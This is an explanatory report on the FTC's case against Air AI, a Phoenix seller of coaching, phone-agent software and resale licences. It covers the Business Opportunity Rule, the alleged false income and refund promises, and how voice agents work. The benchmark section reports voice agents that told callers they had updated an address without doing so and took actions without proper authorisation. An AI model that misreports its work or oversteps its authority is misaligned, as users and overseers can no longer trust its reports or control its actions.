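# The FTC's case against Air AI and the ban on selling business opportunities

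## What a business opportunity is and how US law regulates its sale

Air AI, a company based in Phoenix, Arizona, sold business coaching, software that holds telephone conversations, and licences to resell that software. On 24 March 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices deceptive selling, announced a settlement that bans Air AI, five related companies and their owners, Caleb Maddix, Ryan O'Donnell and Thomas Lancer, from selling or marketing business opportunities. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the defendants cannot pay the full amount. The $50,000 will go towards relief for customers. The FTC had sued seven months earlier over alleged false promises of income and refunds. The National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026)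 reported the settlement two days after the announcement. Such an order takes legal force when a judge signs it.

In US law, a business opportunity is an offer to set a buyer up in a new business for a payment, with a promise of help such as customers or sales outlets. Whether a product fits this definition determines which documents the buyer should see before paying and affects how easily the FTC can get the buyer's money back. A much broader ban on deception applies either way.

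### What makes a statement deceptive

Section 5(a) of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It applies to most sellers in the country, with banks the main exception, but does not define "unfair" or "deceptive". The working test for deception comes from a 1983 FTC policy statement. As summarised in *FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital* (Faye and Zhang, 2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it bears on the consumer's decision.

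The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, and even a true statement can be deceptive. Suppose a salesman mentions that one customer made $40,000 last month. If that is true but the other two hundred customers earned nothing, a reasonable listener would still get a false idea of what buyers usually earn. That false idea is material because people buy business opportunities to earn income.

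Sellers must also substantiate claims about income, which means having evidence for a claim when they make it. Faye and Zhang note that FTC investigations often focus on substantiation. A seller who states an income figure without such evidence violates this requirement, even if a buyer later earns that much.

Section 5 does not require a seller to give buyers any documents, though. A doubtful buyer has to investigate alone, and the FTC usually acts after the money is gone. The Business Opportunity Rule is meant to protect buyers before the sale.

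### Which offers the Business Opportunity Rule covers

The FTC first regulated this kind of selling in 1978, when it found widespread deception in the sale of franchises and business opportunities and put both under one rule. A franchisee sells under the franchisor's trademark and works under its close control or with its substantial help, while the buyer of a business opportunity often gets no trademark and has a less close relationship with the seller. The FTC separated the two in 2007, and the current business opportunity rule took effect in March 2012. The FTC describes this history in its January 2025 notice, *Business Opportunity Rule*.

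The regulation itself, as printed in the FTC's *Business Opportunity Rule* (2023), applies when a deal has three features:

1. The seller solicits someone to enter a new business. A new line of business counts, so the owner of an existing firm can be a buyer.
2. The buyer has to pay the seller in order to get the opportunity or start operating it, whether the contract demands the payment or practical necessity does. Reasonable amounts of stock at genuine wholesale prices do not count as such a payment.
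3. The seller states or implies that it, or someone it recommends, will provide locations for equipment such as vending machines, provide outlets, accounts or customers, or buy back what the buyer produces.

Whether the Rule covers a sale depends mostly on whether the seller promises customers or outlets. The Rule defines this promise broadly, so a seller "provides customers" even by recommending a company that finds leads, meaning the contact details of possible customers. But advertising and general advice about business development and training don't count. Someone who sells newcomers a $20,000 course on how to find customers is therefore probably outside the Rule, but including a list of lead-finding companies would probably bring the sale under it.

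In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the FTC applied the Business Opportunity Rule only to Air AI's licences, which allegedly came with a promise of a thousand vetted leads. For the Access Card, Air AI's bundle of coaching and business software, the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act and on the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which forbids misrepresentations in telephone sales.

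### What a buyer must receive, and when

A seller whose offer falls under the Rule must give the buyer a disclosure document at least seven calendar days before the buyer signs a contract or pays anything, whichever comes first. The document is a single page, as the FTC explains in its guide for sellers, though the answers may require attachments. It covers five items:

1. The seller's name, address and telephone number, the salesperson's name, and the date.
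2. Whether the seller makes any earnings claim. If so, the seller attaches a separate earnings claim statement.
3. Whether the seller, its affiliates, or its officers and sales managers have faced a legal action for fraud, misrepresentation or similar conduct in the past ten years, with a list of the cases.
4. Whether the buyer can cancel or get a refund, and on what terms.
5. The name, state and telephone number of everyone who bought the opportunity in the past three years. A seller with more than ten such buyers may list only the ten nearest to the prospective buyer.

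The buyer signs a duplicate of the disclosure document as a receipt. The seller may not add other material to the document or contradict it in the sales pitch. If the seller discloses a refund policy, refusing a refund to a buyer who has met its conditions breaches the Rule as well as the contract.

Under the Rule, an earnings claim is any spoken, written or visual statement to a prospective buyer that conveys a specific level or range of sales, income or profit. It need not contain a number; one of the Rule's examples is "earn enough to buy a Porsche". When a seller makes an earnings claim, it must have a reasonable basis for the claim and written material that substantiates it. The seller must also show that material to the buyer or the FTC on request and give the buyer the earnings claim statement.

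In the earnings claim statement, the seller must state the claim, the dates between which buyers achieved those earnings, and the number and percentage of all buyers who earned at least as much. The seller must also disclose anything about the successful buyers, such as where they live, that may distinguish them from the prospective buyer. When advertising to the general public, the seller must put the dates and the percentage right beside the claim.

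Suppose a firm charges $12,000 for the right to resell appointment-booking software to dentists and promises each buyer a list of 50 interested practices. Its salesman tells Dana, a retired teacher, that resellers make $5,000 a month. The Rule applies because Dana would be paying to enter a new business on a promise of customers, and the salesman's statement about income is an earnings claim.

If the firm emails Dana the papers on 1 June, it cannot take a signature or a deposit before 8 June. On the disclosure page, it identifies itself and the salesman. It ticks "yes" for legal actions because its sales manager was a defendant in a fraud suit four years ago. The suit counts even though the manager was at a different company then. The firm also ticks "yes" for refunds, attaches the terms, and lists the ten earlier buyers who live nearest to Dana. In the earnings claim statement, it reports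 that 6 of its 80 buyers, or 7.5%, made at least $5,000 a month last year, and that all six already ran dental supply businesses.

The salesman's figure was true for at least one buyer. Dana, who has never sold anything to a dentist, now also knows about the other 74 buyers and has a week to call some of them. The FTC's complaint alleges that Air AI gave people who bought its licences neither a disclosure document nor an earnings claim statement.

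### How the FTC gets money back for buyers

Whether the FTC can recover money depends heavily on which law the seller broke. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop the unlawful conduct. For decades the FTC also used Section 13(b) to win billions of dollars in refunds for buyers. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021, when it held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not authorise equitable monetary relief, such as restitution (returning victims' money) or disgorgement (giving up the gains).

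Since then the FTC has needed another legal basis to seek money. Section 19 of the same Act provides one when a seller has broken an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can go straight to court, and the court can order refunds and other redress for the people who lost money. Section 19 covers violations of the Business Opportunity Rule, and it also covers violations of the Telemarketing Sales Rule because Congress told the courts to treat the latter in the same way.

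Section 19 also applies to deception that breaks no rule, but the process is much slower. The FTC must first win an administrative order against the seller and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

It is a little odd that two sellers who tell the same lie about income can face different remedies. A seller who also promised to provide customers has broken the Business Opportunity Rule, and the FTC can sue for refunds at once. A seller who offered only advice, entirely through a website, may have broken only Section 5, and the FTC can quickly get little more than an order to stop. If that seller closed the sale by telephone, the Telemarketing Sales Rule may let the FTC seek refunds. This helps explain why the FTC invoked both rules against Air AI and asked the court for relief under Section 19 as well as Section 13(b).

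Buyers entitled to refunds may not recover all their money if the seller has none left. In 2022 the FTC sued DK Automation for breaking the Business Opportunity Rule, among other claims, and obtained an agreed judgment of more than $52 million. Part of that judgment, too, was suspended because the defendants had limited ability to pay.

### The proposal to cover business coaching

On 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, the FTC announced a proposal to extend the Business Opportunity Rule to business coaching, investment opportunities and other offers that claim to help people earn income. The commissioners had approved it by three votes to two. Sellers of coaching would have to avoid material misrepresentations and have written evidence for any earnings claim. The FTC said they would also have to show that evidence to buyers who asked.

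They would not have to meet the full disclosure duties that apply to traditional business opportunities, as Marinello pointed out to direct-selling companies in *Proposed Rule Changes and an Executive Order*. The bigger change would be that a coaching company that lied about income would have broken a rule, so the FTC could sue it for refunds under Section 19 and for civil penalties.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had earlier argued against new regulation. It suggested that buyers would not be misled about earnings because they could find the truth online or from someone who had come across such offers. The FTC replied in its notice that the law does not make consumers responsible for uncovering a deception, and that people often ignore information that is merely available somewhere. It cited 2019 research by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, which found that people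 keep using financial advisers with long public records of misconduct. This is a fair answer to the Chamber and a good argument for making sellers give buyers the facts directly. The proposal would have required less of this from coaching companies than from other sellers.

The proposal has not become law. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), who later became the FTC's chairman, acknowledged that some of the proposed rules "may be in the public interest" but argued that the decision belonged to the incoming Trump administration. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop sending rules to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until his own appointees had approved them. The 60-day public comment period was to begin only once the proposal was published there.

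Faye and Zhang described the proposal as still pending in June 2026. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda*, published on 14 August 2026, lists the Business Opportunity Rule among eleven current rulemakings but gives no date or next step for it. As of late 2026, the Rule still does not cover coaching sold without a promise of customers, outlets or a buy-back.

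## What Air AI sold and how its phone agent performed

Air AI sold coaching before it moved into software. In its complaint, the FTC alleges deception dating from at least February 2023 and says the company first sold the Access Card and related coaching, sometimes under the name Scale 13. According to The Org's company profile, *Air AI*, Caleb Maddix was chief executive and co-founder, and the company had between 11 and 50 employees. The FTC describes Ryan O'Donnell as a managing member and Thomas Lancer as a principal. Air AI and its five sister companies shared an address in Phoenix that appears to be a co-working space.

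Air AI became known for its phone agent, which Maddix announced on Twitter on 15 July 2023 with a demonstration call. In the tweet, reproduced in Jack's newsletter *The Daily Update*, Maddix wrote that the agent could hold sales and customer service calls of 5 to 40 minutes, sound human, and carry out actions in 5,000 other applications. Maddix also said that more than 50,000 businesses had joined the list to test it and that it was already handling live calls. Tech Newsday's *Air AI launches AI-based customer support* repeated the 50,000 figure and suggested uses ranging from sales to therapy. The agent was then a trial (beta) version, and a public release was expected within months.

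The demonstration spread quickly, but trade reporter Mitchell (2023), in *The Wildest Week In Customer Experience AI… So Far*, thought it was probably staged, because the two parties settled the time of a test drive without ever discussing the day. The agent also acknowledged each answer and moved on to its next question without showing that it had understood. Older techniques such as entity extraction, in which software picks names or times out of a sentence, could do that much. Mitchell still found the voice impressive. But a buyer can learn very little from a good voice about how the agent handles unexpected questions, and the FTC later alleged that it often failed when callers asked them.

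### What came with the Access Card

Air AI charged between $15,000 and $30,000 for the Access Card. The FTC believes that customers who paid more got nothing extra. The bundle's software consisted of four tools called Max, Midas, Sherlock and Odin. Odin was the phone agent.

| Part | What Air AI promised | What buyers got, as the FTC alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | A step-by-step course, live group calls, and daily one-to-one coaching with the founders | Group calls only, with little chance to ask questions and answers that seldom solved the problem |
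| Technical support | A large team for each customer, on a private messaging channel | Late replies or none, and advice that often did not help |
| Max | Software that dials telephone numbers automatically | No specific fault alleged |
| Midas | A checkout that would match the buyer's own customers with lenders | No specific fault alleged, but Air AI also used it to arrange loans for people buying from Air AI |
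| Sherlock | An analytics tool to find what was holding a business back, or first notice of its release | Nothing, because the tool never appeared |
| Odin | A phone agent able to do a full-time employee's entire job | For some buyers, nothing; for others, software that often failed at basic tasks |

Buyers received the group calls on Air AI's list of benefits, which were part of the coaching they had paid for, but allegedly never received the individual help. At least some buyers had to finish one module of the course before they could open the next, so those who got stuck and could not get an answer were unable to continue. Meanwhile, the three or six months in which Air AI had said the purchase would pay for itself ran out.

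Air AI made its largest claims about Odin, its phone agent. In one marketing video, the company compared Odin with an "average rep." It said the rep took 3.2 months to get up to speed, needed managers, and cost $115,000 to replace. It said Odin worked around the clock and needed no management or time to learn the job, and that a customer could "hire" 100,000 copies at once. Elsewhere, the company said Odin had infinite memory and perfect recall.

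The FTC alleges that the agent often could not place calls to businesses, schedule appointments, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. To make it work at all, customers allegedly had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask. Any phone agent needs some information from the customer, such as a plumber's prices, but spending weeks writing answers amounts to training the agent, which Air AI had promised would not be necessary.

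### What the licence added

The FTC alleges that when Air AI could not deliver the services it had advertised, it began to sell the phone agent separately, along with licences to use the agent and resell it to other businesses. Some people who answered an advertisement for the phone agent wanted it only for their own firms, but sales staff steered them towards a licence.

Licences typically cost $25,000 to $100,000, though Air AI charged some buyers as little as $9,800. It sold them in tiers and promised more benefits at higher prices. A licence also came with some coaching, and Air AI allegedly promised leads as well. Air AI billed for the phone agent by the minute, and licence holders would receive a share of what the businesses they brought in spent on calls. The company told buyers that the agent would be easy to sell because it was much better and cheaper than human staff.

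Licence holders paid a large sum at the start and earned money only while their clients' agents were making calls. The licence was therefore worth very little if the agent did not work, since a business that hears it fail on the first few calls is unlikely to pay for more. The FTC alleges that many licence holders could not resell the agent to anyone, and it blames the software's quality.

### How a phone agent works

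Air AI's design is not public, but the standard arrangement for speech agents is what the testing firm Artificial Analysis calls a cascaded system. According to the firm's *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, a coordinating program connects one model that turns speech into text, another that writes replies, and a third that turns text into speech. The parts can come from different companies. In July 2026, for example, the voice company ElevenLabs combined its own speech models with a language model from Google.

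Suppose a woman rings a garage to have her car serviced.

1. The telephone line delivers her voice as a stream of compressed sound. The agent has to judge when she has finished speaking, usually from the length of a silence.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, such as "Can you fit me in on Thursday?"
3. A language model, which is a program trained to predict text, receives those words together with the conversation so far and the garage's written instructions. The instructions might cover opening hours, prices and what to do about an angry customer. The model then writes what should come next.
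4. If the reply depends on outside information, the model first writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Here it asks for Thursday's free slots. The coordinating program passes the request to the garage's calendar, which returns 9:30 and 14:00. Once the caller has chosen, another tool call makes the booking.
5. Speech synthesis reads the model's reply aloud, ideally within about a second of the caller's last word.

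Some newer agents work without a transcript. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes "audio-native" models that take in speech and produce speech directly. These models still need tool calls to carry out tasks.

In a cascade, each part works from the previous part's output. If speech recognition turns "Thursday" into "Tuesday", the language model has no recording to check, so it will offer the caller a slot on Tuesday.

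### Where the alleged faults could arise

Nobody outside Air AI can trace a particular fault to its cause without the company's code or call logs, but the general method suggests some likely causes.

Customers reported that the agent read its instructions aloud. Speech synthesis voices any text it receives, so the coordinating program has to keep instructions out of that text. For example, a script might contain the line "If the customer hesitates, mention the discount." The language model should follow that line without repeating it. If the model copies the line into its reply, or the program treats it as dialogue, the customer hears the instruction.

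Invented answers probably come from the language model, which produces plausible text whether or not its instructions contain the relevant fact, and may guess when they don't. A developer can reduce this by telling the model to admit when it does not know, or by making it look facts up before answering. Air AI's customers allegedly had to write an answer to every possible question, which is a crude version of the same remedy because it doesn't cover questions they didn't anticipate.

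Errors in names and email addresses point to speech recognition. Telephone lines cut off the higher frequencies, which makes "f" and "s" hard to tell apart. The surrounding words help in an ordinary sentence, but an email address offers few such clues. Recognisers are usually judged by the share of words they get wrong, which can hide the problem. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports a test on 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two widely used recognisers each got about 10% of words wrong, but one preserved 87.31% of the exact values and the other 78.81%.

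At those rates, if a booking needs a name, a phone number and an email address, and errors in each are independent, the better recogniser gets all three right about 67% of the time and the weaker one about 49%. The recordings were not telephone calls, so the figures for a real phone agent could differ a good deal. An agent can also correct errors by reading the details back to the caller.

Customers also said the agent hung up on people moments after they answered and kept talking to voicemail. These could be opposite errors in the same component. A system that makes outbound calls must detect whether a person or a machine has picked up. A person usually says "Hello?" and waits, while a recorded greeting runs for several seconds and ends in a beep. A detector that is too quick to classify a call as a machine can make the system hang up on people, while one that is too slow lets the agent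 deliver its pitch to voicemail. A dropped connection or a tool call that ends the conversation by mistake could also cause a sudden hang-up.

### The agent for a building company

The FTC's most detailed example concerns a licence holder who hoped to sell the phone agent to a building company. He tried to build a test agent that would answer questions about a few floor plans and schedule follow-up meetings with potential customers. This was a small job for a phone agent, since the facts would fit on a few pages and the only action it had to take was booking meetings.

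He allegedly worked on it for months. The agent read out parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people just after they answered, and had trouble transcribing even basic details. He found ways around many of these flaws, but the agent still strayed from its script and made up answers to questions when he had not supplied any.

A builder could hardly tolerate that last fault, because if the agent makes up an answer and tells a caller that a house has room for a second car, the customer will expect something that is not in the plans. The licence holder concluded that he could not show the product to the company at all, so he never got to the selling that the licence was meant to let him do. The months of unpaid work also cast doubt on Air AI's claim that its agent performed above average from the first day.

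The FTC chose this example for its lawsuit, and a single case cannot show how many agents failed in this way. But the task was ordinary, and the account is specific enough that Air AI could have checked it against its own records.

A second licence holder gave a similar account in an undated Change.org petition, *Stop Air AI LLC(a robo call company) & Caleb Maddix from Defrauding*. The petition is one customer's testimony, and no court has tested it. Its author, who calls Maddix one of three founders, saw an Instagram advertisement for software that could handle 40-minute calls and had supposedly run campaigns for Apple and Tesla. After a hard sell and the promise of a refund, the author paid $50,000 for a licence.

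The author then spent 120 days trying and failing to set up an agent to answer incoming calls. It gave callers random information instead of the answers the author had provided, and repeated calls to support did not fix it. On outgoing calls, the agent kept talking after reaching voicemail. The author calculated that outgoing calls cost three times the advertised rate. *Air AI Reviews for 2026*, from the software directory Tekpon, lists a rate of $0.11 a minute for outgoing calls plus telephone charges, which may explain part of the difference.

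The petition and the FTC's example both describe the most important fault, an agent that gave callers information its owner had not supplied. The petition's 120-day refund period also matches a term the FTC quotes from Air AI's licence contracts, which makes it more likely that the petitioner was a customer. The two accounts may not be fully independent, because people who post petitions often complain to regulators as well.

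### What voice agents can do in 2026

The accounts of Air AI's phone agent date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and voice agents have improved greatly since. One measure of this is the τ-Voice test, for which Ray and colleagues built 278 customer service tasks for an imaginary shop, airline and telephone company, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting a delivery address in the same call. A simulated caller speaks to the agent over a simulated telephone line. In the realistic version, callers have various accents, dogs bark, and people interrupt or say "hold on" to someone else in the room. An agent passes only if the company's database is correct after the call and the agent told the caller what it needed to, so an agent that says it has changed the address without doing so fails.

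The paper appeared in March 2026 and covered models from OpenAI, Google and xAI released in the preceding months. These models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. A strong model working in text completed 85%.

Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls, and some of the errors resemble those in the complaint against Air AI. Agents wrote down names and email addresses wrongly even when callers spelled them letter by letter, so they could not confirm who was calling. One agent said it had updated a shipping address without making any tool call. Others stopped responding. Much larger companies' models still had these faults at the start of 2026, so the faults do not prove that Air AI's software was unusually bad, but Air AI differed in what it told its customers to expect.

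The best score then rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to *𝜏-voice*, a progress report from Sierra, the company behind the test. The report credited much of the rise to voice models that reason before they answer. In October, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* (Riley, 2026) reported 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0. By late November, Phonic 1 had the best score on version 2.0 of the test, 79.9%, according to Artificial Analysis' ranking of speech models, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*.

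Agents do even better on simpler jobs. For Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants held live conversations with voice agents to complete tasks such as ordering takeaway food or booking a dental appointment. The best agent completed 94.7% of the tasks that required a tool call. The agent people most liked talking to completed only 74.6%, and some calls sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed, so a pleasant demonstration can still mislead a buyer in 2026.

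Companies now use these agents on a large scale. Riley reported that Grok Voice answers about 20,000 customer calls a day for the satellite internet service Starlink and resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. Conversations with several people remain harder. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that serve a group over one audio channel, such as a family in a car whose members want different things. The best systems handled every person's request correctly and protected private information in 62% to 65% of cases, though an agent could pass even if it took some actions without proper authorisation.

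In the Artificial Analysis ranking, OpenAI's voice model of August 2025, released two years after Maddix's announcement, resolved only 30.4% of the τ-Voice calls. A phone agent that could do a service worker's entire job in 2023 would have been far ahead of that model. But the same model completed 89.4% of the simpler tasks with human callers, and those tasks are much more like answering questions about a few floor plans and booking a meeting.

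## How Air AI sold its products: income promises, loans and refund guarantees

Air AI found possible buyers through advertisements, called them, had them watch a video, and then called again to close the sale. The FTC alleges that the company made false claims about income and refunds throughout this process and cost buyers roughly $19 million in total.

### From the advertisement to the closing call

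Buyers usually came across Air AI on social media or the company's website. Some advertisements promoted coaching, and one buyer recalled a claim that Air AI could rapidly triple a company's income. Others promoted the phone agent, or a "VIP" licence that included the right to resell it. Interested people left their contact details.

Air AI then called prospective buyers. On the first call, a salesperson might ask a few basic questions about the buyer's business or business idea. Staff allegedly told buyers they were "perfect" candidates regardless of their answers, though the answers may have given the salesperson some idea of what the buyer could afford.

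Before the closing call, buyers had to watch what the FTC calls a "Precall Video", a long sales pitch with more claims about income. Staff allegedly insisted on this and followed up to make sure everyone had watched it. Buyers had nobody to question about the figures while they watched.

On the closing call, staff allegedly warned that Air AI had a limited number of licences to sell and that a buyer who waited might miss out. If the buyer worried about the price or whether the product worked, staff brought up the refund guarantee. The company repeated its claims in text messages and emails between calls.

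Staff steered buyers who had asked only about the phone agent towards a licence, which was a much bigger commitment. Air AI's *Refund Policy*, an undated page on its website, describes the phone agent as a pay-as-you-go service that customers could stop using at any time. A licence cost at least $9,800 before the agent made any calls.

The FTC alleged that Air AI persistently called, texted and emailed people. One person's unverified complaint from December 2023 fits that allegation. It was published by the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a private organisation that collects complaints about companies. The complainant, who had tested the phone agent and found it faulty, said the founder called at inappropriate hours. After the complainant asked him to stop, the company's sales bots began calling at all times of day.

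### What Air AI said buyers would earn

Air AI's main promise to Access Card buyers was that they would quickly earn back what they had paid. The FTC alleges that staff told one buyer by phone that $30,000 was "nothing" compared with what the program would bring in. They also said that buyers could pay off any loan within a year, and that some were making a million dollars a year. In advertisements and videos, the company said that Access Card holders would soon earn three times their current business income. Its contracts offered a bonus lesson on how Air AI's own team would recoup the price in 14 days.

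Air AI made larger claims for the licence. Staff allegedly said on calls that a recent licence holder had generated $450,000 in revenue in the first thirty days. Emails linked to testimonials with titles such as "$0-$300k in first month!" and to demonstrations that supposedly showed more than $383,000 in sales in a single day. In its videos, Air AI promised access to AirU, a system for finding clients that it said had taken six of eight service companies to over $1 million a month.

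The FTC calls these claims "fantasy". It alleges that most buyers did not make the promised money and that Air AI gave no spoken or written disclaimer about earnings. The complaint does not address each testimonial, so some of the figures may be accurate, though not necessarily typical. The AirU figures are even less useful to a buyer, because a company that Air AI's own team had helped to grow is not much like a newcomer with a licence and a list of leads.

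In a marketing video, Air AI said that in the "worst case" a licence holder who changed direction could resell the licence at break-even, or even at a large profit. But Air AI was still selling new licences itself, some for as little as $9,800, so a holder trying to recover $100,000 would have had to compete with the company. The holder would also have had to explain to potential buyers why he was leaving the business. The FTC believes that most people who bought licences could not resell them.

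### How many phone agents would pay for a licence

Air AI's videos said that licence holders would receive a share of what their clients spent on calls. The company called each copy of its phone agent a "rep". It said that a client using just ten reps, which it called a "very, very, very, very, very small client", would bring the licence holder about $10,000 a year in profit, and that a client with 12,000 reps would bring in $1 million a month.

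Both figures work out to about $83 per rep per month. Ten reps at $10,000 a year is $1,000 per rep per year, and $1 million a month divided among 12,000 reps gives the same monthly rate. Air AI evidently calculated both figures by multiplying one rate by the client's number of reps.

The same rate shows what some of the company's other claims would require:

| Income in Air AI's marketing | Reps needed at about $83 a month each |
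|---|---|
| $10,000 a year | 10 |
| $33,000 a month | about 400 |
| $79,620 in 30 days | about 955 |
| $450,000 in the first 30 days | 5,400 |
| $1 million a month | 12,000 |
| $10 million a month | 120,000 |

Air AI attached the last figure to a client with over 100,000 reps, so it rounded up considerably. The middle rows are less certain, because the people in the testimonials may have charged their clients other fees, such as payment for setting up the agent. If they earned only their share of call spending, the licence holder with $450,000 would have needed 5,400 reps running from the first day, while the one in the FTC's main example worked for months on one rep.

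The number of reps a licence holder needs to break even is the licence's price divided by $83.33 and then by the number of months the reps will run. Over a full year, the holder of a $100,000 licence would need 100 reps, the holder of a $25,000 licence would need 25, and the holder of the cheapest, at $9,800, would need about ten. These figures exclude advertising, loan interest and the licence holder's own time. Recovering $100,000 within 120 days, when the licence holder could first ask for a refund, would take about 300 reps.

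On paper this looks possible. A hundred reps is ten clients of the size Air AI called very small, and the company allegedly promised a thousand vetted leads. If one lead in a hundred signed up for ten reps and stayed for a year, the buyer would earn back the price of the most expensive licence. I can see why this sum might have encouraged a careful buyer.

The calculation leaves out the chance of signing no clients, which allegedly happened to many licence holders. Someone with no clients loses the whole price, whatever the rate per rep. Buyers therefore most needed to know how many earlier licence holders had earned anything, and an earnings claim statement would have given them close to that information.

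Even with clients, a licence holder's income depended on heavy use. Air AI allegedly quoted profit per rep rather than per minute, so it never had to state how much use was needed. At the $0.11 a minute that Tekpon lists for outgoing calls, a licence holder with a hypothetical 10% share would earn $83 from a rep only if it talked for about 126 hours a month, or around six hours every working day.

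### Prices that varied and loans to cover them

The FTC alleges that Air AI appeared to set its prices by how much each buyer could pay. The company sold licences in tiers but showed no tiers to buyers of the Access Card, and one buyer might pay twice as much for the card as another.

One man told Air AI that he could not afford $30,000. Staff allegedly replied that they believed in his business so much that they would help him borrow $15,000 and let him pay the other half out of his future sales. He never got the business going and made no sales. He now thinks Air AI made the offer to save the deal and never expected to collect the second $15,000. If he is right, the real price was $15,000, and staff presented a discount as an investment in his business.

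Another buyer had already taken out a $15,000 personal loan when Air AI allegedly persuaded her to open a credit card with a $4,500 limit. She refused to spend the full $4,500 on the Access Card. Staff called to negotiate how much she would charge, and she eventually agreed to put another $1,000 on the credit card.

Many buyers paid with one or more credit cards. For those who could not pay, Air AI allegedly used its Midas software to arrange loans and instalment contracts with outside lenders, at interest rates of up to 24.99%. The complaint does not give the length of the loans, but if a buyer repaid $15,000 over three years at the top rate, the loan would cost about $596 a month and $21,470 in total, including nearly $6,500 in interest.

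With loans of this kind, Air AI had its money once the lender paid for the Access Card, but the buyer owed monthly payments whether or not the coaching produced any income.

### What the refund guarantees promised

Air AI put its guarantees in writing. The terms varied between contracts, but the FTC quotes or describes three main promises:

- An Access Card buyer could have an unconditional refund within 72 hours of purchase.
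- An Access Card buyer who had not used Air AI to generate revenue of at least double the price within six months could cancel and get the full price back. Staff told some buyers that the period was three months.
- A licence holder who was dissatisfied for any reason could have Air AI buy the licence back at full price, but "no sooner than 120 days after signing". Some contracts added conditions, such as making a certain number of calls with the phone agent.

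The six-month promise was narrower than it sounded because it referred to revenue rather than profit. A coach who paid $20,000 for the Access Card, spent $35,000 on advertising and took in $40,000 would have lost $15,000. She would still have had no claim to a refund, because her revenue was twice the card's price.

The guarantee did not cover interest either. Someone who borrowed $15,000 on the terms above would have paid about $1,780 in interest after six months, which even a prompt refund of the purchase price would not have returned.

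A refund guarantee greatly changes the decision to buy. Suppose a buyer is considering a $30,000 Access Card and thinks there is a 20% chance of earning $60,000 with it and an 80% chance of earning nothing. Without a guarantee, the buyer would lose $18,000 on average. If Air AI were certain to refund the price after a failure, the buyer would gain $6,000 on average. If it paid only one refund in ten, the buyer would lose $15,600 on average.

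So the buyer's decision depended mainly on whether Air AI would honor its refund guarantee, and much less on whether the product worked. This is probably why staff brought up the guarantee whenever someone hesitated. One man who could afford only a $2,500 deposit allegedly borrowed another $17,000 after staff repeated the promise.

One buyer grew uncomfortable and tried to cancel within 72 hours, as his contract allowed. Air AI staff allegedly talked him out of it by pointing to the refund he could claim later under the longer guarantee. That refund depended on his results and on the company still having money months afterwards, whereas cancelling only required him to meet the deadline.

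The refund policy on Air AI's website was far less generous. It offered an unconditional refund on only the first $100 of spending, within 30 days, and after that allowed refunds only for billing errors. The policy also covered licence holders unless their contracts said otherwise, so the buy-back clause should have taken priority for those who had one. It counted time that the agent spent talking to voicemail as a billing error, which suggests that Air AI knew this could happen.

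### What it takes to honour such a guarantee

A refund guarantee is often a good sign, because a seller will pay few refunds if the product works and should face ruinous claims if it doesn't. A buyer who reasoned this way about Air AI was not foolish, but the reasoning assumes that the seller has money to lose and expects to still be in business when buyers claim refunds.

Suppose a company sells 100 Access Cards at $20,000 each, taking in $2 million, and spends $1.2 million on advertising, commissions, staff and software. The remaining $800,000 is enough for 40 refunds. If more than 40 buyers miss the target and ask for their money back, the company cannot pay them all from those sales.

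The share of buyers who can fail and still get refunds equals the share of revenue the company has kept. If it expects most buyers to succeed, it can spend most of its revenue, but if it expects most to fail, it has to hold most of the money until the guarantees expire, which leaves very little to run the business on. The only other sources of money are outside investors and new customers, and new customers are a poor source because each one who buys with the same guarantee may also want a refund.

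The FTC alleges that most of Air AI's buyers made no money. If so, the company owed refunds to a large share of its customers and would have needed very large reserves to pay them.

### What happened when buyers asked for their money

According to the FTC, Air AI very rarely honoured the guarantee. It allegedly delayed for months, telling buyers that it would issue refunds as soon as it could or that the money was on its way. Some buyers lost access to the coaching or software as soon as they asked for a refund, while their loan payments continued.

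The customer petition *Stop Air AI LLC(a robo call company) & Caleb Maddix from Defrauding* reports the same outcome. Its author waited out the 120 days, but Air AI never refunded the $50,000 licence. The petition also says a former employee admitted that the company funded its operations by promising refunds it never paid. The admission is second-hand and the employee is unnamed, so it deserves little weight on its own.

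Public complaints were accumulating by then. The FTC counted 78 one-star reviews of Air AI on Trustpilot and three positive ones. Unhappy customers are more likely to write reviews, so the ratio does not measure how many buyers were dissatisfied, but three is very few for a company that claimed such results. In July 2024, the Better Business Bureau (BBB) opened an inquiry after customers complained about missing refunds, software that did not match the advertising, and unanswered calls and letters. It also asked Air AI to substantiate, change or drop claims such as "infinite memory, perfect recall". The company had not replied to that request by 31 July, according to its BBB profile.

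In its complaint, the FTC said a single buyer could lose as much as $100,000, the top price of a licence. In its press release, it gave the figure as $250,000 and did not explain the difference. The trade publication CFO Dive repeated the higher figure in its report on the lawsuit and could not immediately reach an Air AI spokesperson.

### The email of August 2024

In August 2024, O'Donnell emailed several customers who were waiting for refunds. The email, which the FTC quotes at length, is the fullest explanation from the owners in the complaint.

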